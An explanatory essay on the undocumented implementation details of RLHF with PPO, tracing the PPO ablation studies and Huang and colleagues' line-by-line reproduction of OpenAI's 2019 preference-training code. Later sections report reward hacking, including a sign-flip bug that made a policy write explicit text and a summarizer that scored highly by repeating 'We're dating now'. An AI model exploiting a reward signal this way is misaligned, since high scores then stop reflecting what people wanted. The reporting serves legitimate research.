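# Undocumented know-how in RLHF with PPO, and how simpler training objectives reduced the need for it

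## How RLHF with PPO works and where unwritten knowledge enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Researchers applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and soon afterwards to language models that summarize text. Its best-known early product was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

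The standard form of RLHF uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. The method fits into a handful of equations, but groups outside OpenAI struggled to repeat OpenAI's results, partly because the papers left out settings, conventions and routine checks. In 2023, a simpler method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaced the reinforcement learning with a single loss function, which seemed to make much of this know-how unnecessary. Whether it did depends on what the know-how consisted of, which is easiest to see by going through how RLHF with PPO works.

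### The three stages

Training starts from a pretrained language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to a set of prompts and the model trains to reproduce them, which produces the SFT model. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts.

The second stage produces the reward model. Labelers rank several responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser. The reward model is a copy of the SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, and it trains on this loss:

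$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected. The model gives a response the score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the choices labelers made.

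The OpenAI labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch fixed this. The team also chose a reward model of 6 billion parameters, partly because training one of 175 billion could be unstable. The paper records both choices, but a reader who had only the loss function would have had to discover them.

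In the third stage the language model, now called the policy, trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The average is over responses the policy generates, so the averaged logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term is therefore called the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy that maximizes the reward model's score without it can end up producing responses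 that score well but read badly.

### One step of PPO

PPO training uses four models. It updates the policy and the value network, which predicts how much reward is still to come, and keeps the reward model and the reference model frozen. Holding all four takes a lot of memory. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and still moved the two frozen models to ordinary computer memory.

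Each step begins with the policy generating a response, token by token, to each prompt in a batch. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms, where each token is an action $a_t$, the prompt plus the tokens so far is the state $s_t$, and the environment only appends the new token. The program stores the probability the policy gave each token it chose.

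Next, the reward model gives each finished response a single score. A response of a hundred tokens gets this score only at its end, with no indication of which tokens deserved it.

The program then subtracts the KL penalty, one token at a time. Every token gets the reward

$$R_t = -\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

and the last token gets the reward model's score on top. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 where the reference model gives 0.25, the logarithm is 0.69, and with $\beta$ at, say, 0.05 the token costs about 0.035 points.

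To spread the final score over the tokens, PPO estimates an advantage for each: how much better things turned out than the value network expected. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use an estimator called generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

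$V(s_t)$ is the value network's prediction at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at that token. Suppose the network predicts a reward of 2 for a summary, then the policy adds a false detail and the prediction drops to 1. Here $\delta_t$ is about −1, and the update will make that token less likely. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the value network. At 0 the estimate uses only the next prediction, and at 1 it uses the rewards that actually followed.

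The PPO paper gives the last exponent in this series as $T-t+1$, where $T$ marks the end of the segment, but the pattern requires $T-t-1$. A newcomer might spend an afternoon on this error, which anyone who has implemented the estimator before corrects without thinking.

Last comes the update. PPO compares the policy under training with the version that wrote the responses, through the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$, and maximizes the clipped objective

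$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ often set to 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops helping at 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum, clipping applies only where the change would improve the objective, and a move in the wrong direction still counts in full. PPO makes several passes over the same batch in minibatches, while the value network trains on the squared error between its predictions and the returns. Then the program discards the batch and the policy generates new responses.

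These equations don't specify how to initialize the value network (OpenAI copied it from the reward model), how many passes to make, whether to rescale the advantages before using them, or how to handle randomness inside the network. An implementer has to choose each of these before the program will run.

### Know-how that stays with people

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have "tacit knowledge", and the sociologist Harry Collins found a way to study it in laboratories. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed groups that were trying to build the same gas laser, which works at atmospheric pressure. Success was easy to judge because the laser either fired or did not. Someone who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days. Laboratories that worked only from written instructions failed until they visited a working laboratory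 or had close contact with its staff. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he explained that a builder with only the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. Its lead to the top electrode was then too long and had too much inductance for the laser to work. Visitors to another laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement that Western groups took some twenty years to repeat.

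Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the argument to nuclear weapons. They defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" and so cannot be passed on effectively in documents or computer files, a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. In The Independent, they recalled that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and building them again would partly resemble inventing them anew.

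Software differs from lasers and bombs because a program contains every number that its author set, while a circuit diagram omits details such as the length of a wire. Much of what people call tacit in machine learning is therefore not tacit in Collins's stricter sense, which refers to rules that perhaps nobody can formulate. People usually use the word for several different things, and it helps to distinguish them.

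Developers never wrote down some of what they knew, mostly the reasons for their choices and what they had tried and dropped. For example, OpenAI's public PPO code for Atari games includes a wrapper that presses the "fire" button whenever a game restarts. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) found no paper that mentions this wrapper, and according to anecdotal accounts, people at DeepMind and OpenAI did not know where it came from.

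Other details are recorded only in code. The same compilers found that OpenAI's program sets epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer, to 0.00001, while the common library PyTorch uses a value a thousand times smaller. The PPO paper does not mention the constant, and the program offers no option to change it. Sometimes paper and code appear to disagree. OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper gives the spread of the reward model's initial weights as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the model, but Huang and colleagues found $1/\sqrt{d+1}$ in the code. They call this a typo, though it may be a difference in notation, since statisticians often give the variance where programmers give the standard deviation. Readers need the code to know which number to use.

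Practitioners also need skill at finding out why a run fails. At the start of a PPO update the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio $\rho_t$ should equal 1. An experienced practitioner checks this first. If any ratio differs from 1, the program is not reproducing the probabilities it used when sampling. One cause in language models is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so the same text gets a different probability each time. Huang and colleagues disable it for this reason. People would not learn this check from code alone, but a sentence of advice is enough to explain it, so part of the skill can be written down. It is harder to write down which check to try next when all of them pass.

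### PPO before language models

PPO caused this kind of trouble years before anyone used it to train a chatbot. Schulman and colleagues presented it as a simpler successor to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which needs heavier mathematics to put a hard limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policy. They wrote that PPO requires "only few lines of code change" to an ordinary policy gradient program. In their tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped objective scored 0.82 on a normalized scale and the same objective without clipping or a penalty scored −0.39, so clipping appeared to be the reason PPO worked.

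Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, doubted this after going through OpenAI's code. They found nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out, and that were missing from the TRPO program used for comparison. The code divides rewards by a running standard deviation and clips them, normalizes and clips the agent's observations, and clips changes in the value network's predictions. It also initializes the network weights in a special way, uses a particular activation function, lowers the learning rate over time and caps the size of gradients.

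Because of computing limits, they ran a full ablation on only the first four. They trained agents on two simulated walking tasks with all sixteen on-and-off combinations, searching for the best learning rate each time and repeating every run with five random seeds. Reward scaling, the initialization and the falling learning rate each made a marked difference, and the best scores required all three. Clipping the value network did not visibly help.

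Their second experiment separated algorithm from code. They ran PPO and TRPO both with and without the additions, training at least 80 agents for each average reward:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between the first row and the last, and PPO wins easily. When neither algorithm has the additions, PPO's lead shrinks on two tasks and disappears on Walker2d. When both have them, TRPO does much better than PPO on Humanoid. Most of the improvement that researchers had credited to a new objective came from code that the paper hardly discussed.

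Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clipping while keeping the additions, and concluded that PPO often did about as well without it. Their figures only partly support this. The unclipped version matched standard PPO on Humanoid (831 against 806) but scored about 13% lower on Walker2d. It also had an advantage, because they searched for the best combination of additions for it but used OpenAI's fixed set for standard PPO. The learning rates chosen in that search were five to eight times lower than standard PPO's. The smaller steps probably helped limit changes to the policy, as clipping normally does, which would help explain why the 2017 test without clipping went so badly.

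In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google built one program that exposed more than 50 design choices as options, and used it to train over 250,000 agents on five simulated locomotion tasks. They could not vary every choice at random, because agents trained with almost any random combination learned little or nothing. Instead, they started from a configuration close to OpenAI's defaults and varied related choices together, in eight groups. The experiment therefore required settings already known to work roughly, which came from OpenAI's public code.

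The policy's starting point surprised the team most. Shrinking the initial weights in the last layer of the policy network, so that early actions hardly depend on what the agent observes, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Publications rarely mentioned this choice. Normalizing observations was crucial on four of the five tasks. Normalizing the value network's targets was crucial on two but did real harm on Walker2d, and the team could only guess why. Clipping the value loss, which the original code does and the original paper omits, made results worse at every threshold they tried.

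The two studies disagree on some points. The Google team found PPO's objective the best or among the best on all five tasks, but did not compare it with TRPO, so the result is limited evidence for clipping in particular. The weakest objectives it tested had no mechanism for keeping the new policy near the old one. Together, the studies suggest that some such limit matters a good deal and that its exact form matters less. The Google team also got a different result from the earlier work when normalizing the value network on Walker2d, and suggested that this might be because it had switched off value clipping. The effect of one detail can depend on another, so a ranked list of details has limited use outside the program that produced it.

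The 2022 checklist had a different purpose, which was to reproduce OpenAI's results exactly, and its compilers left the ranking of details to others. They first had to choose which version to reproduce. On the Atari game Breakout, the 2017 paper reported a score of about 275, a 2018 version of OpenAI's code scored 114, and the final version scored 409 in the compilers' tests. They chose the final version and found 37 details in it, linking each to its line of code: 13 that apply everywhere, 9 for Atari, 9 for robotics, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for actions with several parts. Their basic program was 322 lines long.

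The source code was already public, but the ICLR Blog Track post attributed much of the difficulty of reproducing PPO to modular design, which scatters one algorithm's details over many files. It recommended single-file programs instead. It also listed some diagnostics besides the ratio check. The KL divergence between updates normally stays below 0.02, and a score of 400 on Breakout is a quick test of whether an implementation is faithful. Because the checklist reproduces OpenAI's PPO, it also includes that version's questionable details. It keeps value clipping, despite evidence that it does nothing or does harm, and a treatment of time limits that the checklist's compilers thought was wrong.

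All of this evidence comes from games and simulated bodies, with networks much smaller than language models and rewards that the simulator computes exactly. Some of the details have no counterpart in text, but others, such as advantage normalization and the optimizer's epsilon, carry over directly. RLHF also adds a reward model, a reference model and a tokenizer, each with its own implementation choices. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024), co-written by Shengyi Huang, one of the checklist's compilers, applies the same line-by-line approach to the code behind OpenAI's first RLHF paper on language models.

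## Reproducing OpenAI's 2019 preference-training code

In September 2019, OpenAI published its first RLHF paper on language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued an excerpt from a book in a way that people would find either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts and news articles. The style tasks needed little data. After the model was trained with 5,000 human comparisons, each a choice of the best among four continuations, people preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

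OpenAI released its code along with the paper. Four years later, Huang and colleagues rewrote the program in the newer libraries PyTorch and JAX and tried to reproduce the original learning curves. Their write-up, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, appeared on the blog of the AI company Hugging Face in October 2023 and in ICLR's blog track in 2024.

### Getting the old program to run

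To compare the two programs, the team first had to run the original. In the README of its *lm-human-preferences* repository, OpenAI marks the code as an archive and warns that it "may no longer work", because the company had moved its files from Google's cloud to Microsoft's. OpenAI had tested the code only with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), on machines with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs and version 1.13.1 of Google's machine learning library TensorFlow.

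Those conditions were close to the only ones that worked. The program splits a large batch across eight GPUs and can't process it in smaller portions, so a single GPU runs out of memory, as do eight V100s with 16 gigabytes each. The newer A100 GPUs have enough memory but don't work with TensorFlow 1. Huang and colleagues attribute this to "Cuda 8+", by which they probably mean the A100's hardware generation, which Nvidia numbers 8.0. They can't mean Nvidia's CUDA software, since OpenAI's instructions call for version 10.0 of it. That left eight V100s with 32 gigabytes each, which only Amazon rented out, at about $31 an hour.

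Some of OpenAI's training text had also been corrupted or lost. The team substituted similar public datasets and could not tell whether this changed the results. The replacement book text was already divided into sentences, so the team switched off the step in OpenAI's code that looks for excerpts beginning and ending at a period.

### What counted as a match

The team's repository, *lm-human-preference-details* by vwxyzjn (Huang's name on GitHub), describes the comparison. Both programs started from the same 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and used the same data and settings. The team ran the new program with ten random seeds on each style task and plotted 17 quantities, whose curves were nearly identical to OpenAI's. These quantities included the reward model's score, the KL divergence from the original model, the penalty strength β, the share of updates that PPO clipped and the value head's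 error.

Matching the original on 17 quantities throughout training is a demanding test of the new code, because a version with a mistake might reach a similar final score by luck but would be unlikely to follow the original on all 17. It is a much weaker test of the paper's findings. Both programs ran on substitute text, with a model about a sixth the size of the one in OpenAI's experiments, and nobody asked people to judge the outputs. The human labels OpenAI released came from comparisons of the larger model's text. The match shows that the new code does what the old code does, but not whether either would reproduce the 2019 human preference results.

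### Padding, positions and sampling

Many of the details concern how text is prepared before training. GPUs process prompts in rectangular batches, so a program has to cut long prompts and fill short ones with a padding token. For the style tasks, OpenAI's program makes every prompt 64 tokens long. GPT-2 has no padding token because its pretraining joined documents end to end and needed no padding. Programmers often pad with the EOS token, which marks the end of a text. OpenAI instead used a number outside GPT-2's vocabulary, which keeps padding distinct from the real end of a text.

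The model must also ignore padding when it counts positions. GPT-2 receives each token together with its position in the sequence, and shifting the position changes the predictions. Huang and colleagues give the example "usually, he would", where two padding tokens separate the prompt "usually" from the three-token response ", he would". OpenAI's code numbers the six tokens 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the comma is at position 1, as it would be without padding. A program that counted from left to right would put the comma at position 3, and the probability of a response would then depend on how much padding its prompt needed.

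With Hugging Face's Transformers library, the team matched OpenAI's numbers by putting the padding on the left and supplying the token positions explicitly. When the library generates text, it works out the positions itself, and according to a comment in the team's code, generation collapsed when they supplied positions there too. The 2019 paper could not have covered this problem, because it arises in a different library from the one OpenAI used.

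OpenAI's 2019 program always samples exactly 24 tokens for a style task, even if the policy produces an EOS token earlier (OpenAI's later summarization code stops there). The Transformers library normally stops at EOS. The obvious fix, passing a setting to the generation function, has no effect because the model's stored configuration overrides it, so the team had to change that configuration. Otherwise, some of their responses would have been shorter than OpenAI's, and the two programs would have scored different text.

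The sampling temperature is easier to get wrong without noticing. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and Ziegler and colleagues used 0.7 for the style tasks. They treated the division as part of the model, so it applies both when the policy samples a token and when PPO computes that token's probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 1. The more likely one has a probability of 0.73 without the division and 0.81 with it. A program that divides only while sampling will pick that token 81% of the time but record a probability of 73%. In an informal test without the division, Huang's team saw the KL divergence rise faster than expected and performance get worse. Checking that PPO's probability ratios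 start at 1 would not reveal the mistake, because the old and new probabilities would both lack the division.

OpenAI's program runs on eight GPUs and gives each a different random seed so they produce different responses. But it shuffles the dataset with the same seed on every GPU, which Huang's team believes is a bug.

### A fixed score for badly ended text

A 24-token continuation often stops mid-sentence, and people find such fragments awkward to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore showed labelers only continuations with a period between tokens 16 and 24, cut off at that period. During PPO training, the program cuts the response at the first period from token 16 onward, replaces the rest with padding, and runs the reward model on the result. If there is no such period, it replaces the reward model's score with −1. For summaries, the rule requires a line break between tokens 55 and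 75.

The 2023 write-up calls all of this "rejection sampling", but that term fits only what the labelers saw. In training, the program keeps the bad responses and penalizes them, which trains the policy to end a sentence before the limit. Without the penalty, many of the policy's responses would be useless to labelers.

A score of −1 is only a punishment if ordinary scores are higher. The reward model's training doesn't guarantee this, because its loss depends on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. OpenAI's program therefore rescales the reward model's output with two numbers, a gain $g$ and a bias $b$:

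$$r_{\text{scaled}} = g\,r + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores that the reward model gives to responses from the original language model. If those scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5. A raw score of 5 then becomes 1. After rescaling, a score of −1 is one standard deviation below the original model's average.

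The 2019 paper mentions that OpenAI normalized the scores to mean 0 and variance 1. Huang and colleagues add from the code that the program does this twice, before and after training the reward model, and always on samples from the untouched original model. Someone who skipped this step would still get a working reward model, but the −1 and the penalty strength β would no longer have the same effect as in OpenAI's runs.

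The value head's initialization also fits this scale. In the 2019 code, the value head is an extra output layer on the policy. All its weights start at zero, so at first it predicts a reward of zero for every token. This is roughly right, since the original model's scores average zero, except for the responses that get −1. A randomly initialized head would make different errors on different tokens, and those errors would enter the first advantages directly. The write-up doesn't test how much damage this would do.

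### The KL penalty and a missing minus sign

With the score in place, the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. The write-up works through the numbers for "usually, he would". Under the original GPT-2, the three response tokens have log probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690. The policy starts as a copy of that model, so at first the differences are zero and there is no penalty. Suppose training has then moved the policy's values to −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339. The policy has become less likely to produce the first two tokens and more likely to produce the third. If β is 0.15 and the reward model gives the response 0.4, the rewards are:

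| Token | Policy minus original | KL part (−0.15 × difference) | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "," | −0.3315 | +0.0497 | | 0.0497 |
| " he" | −0.0426 | +0.0064 | | 0.0064 |
| " would" | 0.6351 | −0.0953 | 0.4 | 0.3047 |

The rewards add up to 0.361, so drifting from the original model has lowered this response's total by about 0.039 points. Individual tokens can receive a small bonus, as the first two do here. But the differences are positive on average over the policy's own samples, so the penalty reduces the policy's reward overall.

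Huang and colleagues print this calculation differently. In both versions of the write-up the KL part has no minus sign, so the last token would get 0.4 plus 0.0953, and the policy would earn more the further it moved from the original model. (The ICLR version also misprints the policy's new log probabilities, which there no longer produce the stated differences.)

OpenAI's program did subtract the KL penalty from the score. The repository by vwxyzjn reproduces samples logged from a run of the original code, with a score, a KL value and a total for each. One sentiment sample has a score of 1.86, a KL of 7.88 and a total of 0.68, which is 1.86 − 0.15 × 7.88. The other samples from OpenAI's code follow the same calculation, and the 2019 paper's formula also subtracts the penalty. The rewritten program does too, so the slip is only in the write-up's prose. It may have come from the write-up's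 name for the KL part, "non-score reward", which suggests adding it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers the company's library for this kind of training, uses the same name for β times the KL and then subtracts it from the score.

The paper by Ziegler's team contains a similar error. Its formula for the reward model's loss is missing a minus sign, so minimizing it as written would train the model to disagree with the labelers.

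Ziegler and colleagues describe a change to their code that reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, this would usually have produced incoherent text, which someone would have noticed quickly, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the language fluent. The team had instructed labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The program ran without any error, and the researchers, who were asleep during the run, discovered the problem only after training had finished.

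### A controller for β

A fixed β doesn't produce a fixed amount of drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β after each batch to reach it:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K\,e_t)$$

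The first part measures how far the current KL is from the target, as a proportion of the target, and caps the result at 20% in either direction. β rises, strengthening the penalty, if the policy has drifted too far, and falls if it has stayed too close. The constant $K$, which the paper gives as 0.1, controls how quickly β changes.

The code has no constant called $K$. Instead, it multiplies the error by the number of steps in the batch divided by a "horizon" of 10,000. With the paper's batch of 1,024 responses for style tasks, this factor is 0.102, so the code agrees with the paper, but a reader has to know the batch size to see that. β starts at 0.15 and the target is 6. If the KL after the first batch were 9, the error would be 50%, the cap would reduce it to 20%, and β would rise by about 2% to 0.153. At that maximum rate, β takes about 35 batches to double, which keeps one unusual batch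 from disrupting training. Anyone who copied the formula and changed the batch size without adjusting the horizon would also change how quickly β adjusts.

In samples from the rewritten program, the scores, KL values and totals correspond to a β of about 0.165 in a sentiment run and about 0.37 in a descriptiveness run, so the controller had raised β from 0.15 in both.

The write-up and the 2019 paper disagree on two points. Huang and colleagues list a KL target of 6 for both style tasks, while the paper gives 6 for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment, possibly because the released settings differ from those used in the published experiments. Huang and colleagues also describe the controller as measuring the KL between the current policy and the previous one and reacting when it leaves a target range, whereas the paper's formula measures the distance from the original model and has a single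 target. Their description fits a 2017 variant of PPO, which doubled the penalty when an update moved the policy too far and halved it when an update moved the policy too little. An implementer who followed this description would limit the size of each update but not the policy's drift over the whole run.

PyTorch's documentation for its reinforcement learning library describes a ready-made version of the controller and cites OpenAI's 2019 file as the source. Some runs use no penalty. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes one such run, with β set to 0, as having a healthy shape.

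### Whitening and value clipping

Before each update, OpenAI's program "whitens" the rewards and the advantages, which means rescaling them to unit variance:

$$\text{whiten}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 10^{-8}}}$$

In this formula, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance over the current minibatch, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. The program applies the formula unchanged to advantages, so about half the tokens in a minibatch get positive advantages and half get negative ones. For rewards, it adds the mean back afterwards. Leaving the mean out would shift every token's reward by the same amount, so when responses can differ in length, the policy could gain by writing more or fewer tokens.

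The rewards already include the KL penalty when they are whitened, so whitening rescales the score and the penalty together. This preserves the balance between them set by β and the reward model's gain. Without whitening, the size of the advantages and of the value head's targets would vary with the spread of scores in each batch.

Here too, the write-up's text doesn't match its code. Huang and colleagues write that setting `shift_mean=True` restores the mean, but their printed code restores it when the option is false. A reader of the Hugging Face version asked about another line, which multiplies by the result of `rsqrt` where the reader expected a division. That line is correct, because `rsqrt` returns one divided by the square root.

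The two libraries also compute variance differently. TensorFlow divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values, and PyTorch by default divides by one less. For nine rewards between 1.2 and 2.0, the team got a variance of 0.0667 in TensorFlow and 0.0750 in PyTorch. After rescaling, the smallest reward was 0.05 in TensorFlow and 0.14 in PyTorch. The difference hardly matters in actual training, where a batch of 1,024 responses with 24 tokens each has 24,576 values and the two variances differ by about 0.004%. But anyone trying to match another program's numbers digit by digit still has to find this discrepancy and rule it out.

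OpenAI's 2019 program also clips the value head's predictions, so one update can't move them far from their earlier values. In earlier tests on simulated robots, this clipping had been useless or harmful. The team reproducing the program kept it because they wanted to match OpenAI's learning curves, and did not test whether it helps with text.

### Epsilon in the Adam optimizer

The most surprising difference was in Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a model's parameters from gradients. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early on, so Adam scales them up. It also adds a small constant, epsilon, to the denominator.

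A careful reader of the 2022 checklist would copy OpenAI's epsilon of 0.00001 into PyTorch. Huang and colleagues found that it has a different effect in the two libraries, because PyTorch adds epsilon after correcting the average of squares and TensorFlow adds it before. With $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ for the corrected averages at step $t$ and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, the two updates are equivalent to

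$$\text{PyTorch: } \frac{\alpha\,\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \frac{\alpha\,\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon\,/\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

Here $\beta_2$ is the decay rate of the running average of squared gradients, normally 0.999, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At the first step $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ is about 0.032, so TensorFlow's epsilon is effectively 32 times larger than PyTorch's. By step 100 it is about three times larger, and after a few thousand steps the two are practically the same. Neither library is wrong, since the paper that introduced Adam contains both versions, one in its main algorithm and the other in the text.

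A larger epsilon slows down parameters with small gradients. If a parameter's gradient at the first step is 0.00001, the same size as epsilon, PyTorch moves it by 50% of the learning rate and TensorFlow by about 3%, a sixteenfold difference. For a gradient a hundred times larger, the steps are 99% and 76% of the learning rate. With the same epsilon value, PyTorch therefore makes much larger updates to parameters with small gradients at the start of training.

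To isolate the effect, the team saved the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on them with each optimizer. They also wrote a PyTorch version of Adam that adds epsilon where TensorFlow does. After the first two passes over the data, the policies had changed by these amounts:

| | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
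| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Variance of changes in log probability | 0.00072 | 0.00467 | 0.00073 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the KL was about six times larger than with OpenAI's optimizer, and PPO clipped ratios 4.4 times as often. One token became 1.8 times as likely as before, whereas OpenAI's optimizer raised no token's probability by more than 23%. Moving epsilon to its position in OpenAI's optimizer brought every figure close to the original, which is strong evidence that the position caused the differences. Changing PyTorch's epsilon to another fixed value would not have had the same effect, because the difference between the two optimizers changes with every step. The matching learning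 curves came from runs with the rewritten optimizer.

It is less certain whether this harms the finished model. On the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, both versions of Adam performed about equally well. On the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused large spikes in KL and score, especially on the sentiment task, and in one run the KL reached 17.5. The team took this as a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. They also suggested that early jumps could compound, since a larger KL means a larger penalty in the next batch, and that this might be connected to the negative KL values other users had reported. They did not test either idea. Someone who checked the new code only on the small model, as most people would to save money, would have had no reason to suspect the optimizer.

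The discrepancy was also hard to find by reading. The 2019 paper names Adam and gives the learning rates, OpenAI's code contains the value of epsilon, and PyTorch documents its own formula. All of this was public, but the difference appears only when someone compares the internals of two libraries. The team had a reason to do that because they were trying to match recorded numbers.

### Summarization

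Huang and colleagues did not reproduce the summarization results. They found the training slow and brittle. A run used only about 30% of the GPUs' capacity and took almost four days, which costs nearly $3,000 at Amazon's price. Repeated runs with small changes had made the style tasks tractable, but they were too expensive for summarization.

The run that Huang's team did complete did not behave as OpenAI had described. Ziegler and colleagues called their summarization models "smart copiers". The version trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, and skipped irrelevant openings. In Huang's run, the reward rose but this behavior did not appear. In one output included in the team's ICLR version, the policy responded to a long post about a couple expecting a child by repeating "We're dating now", and the reward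 model gave this 2.09, about two standard deviations above the original model's average. Another response ended after one sensible sentence, but the program samples past the EOS token, so it went on to generate part of an unrelated news story about a family sent to jail.

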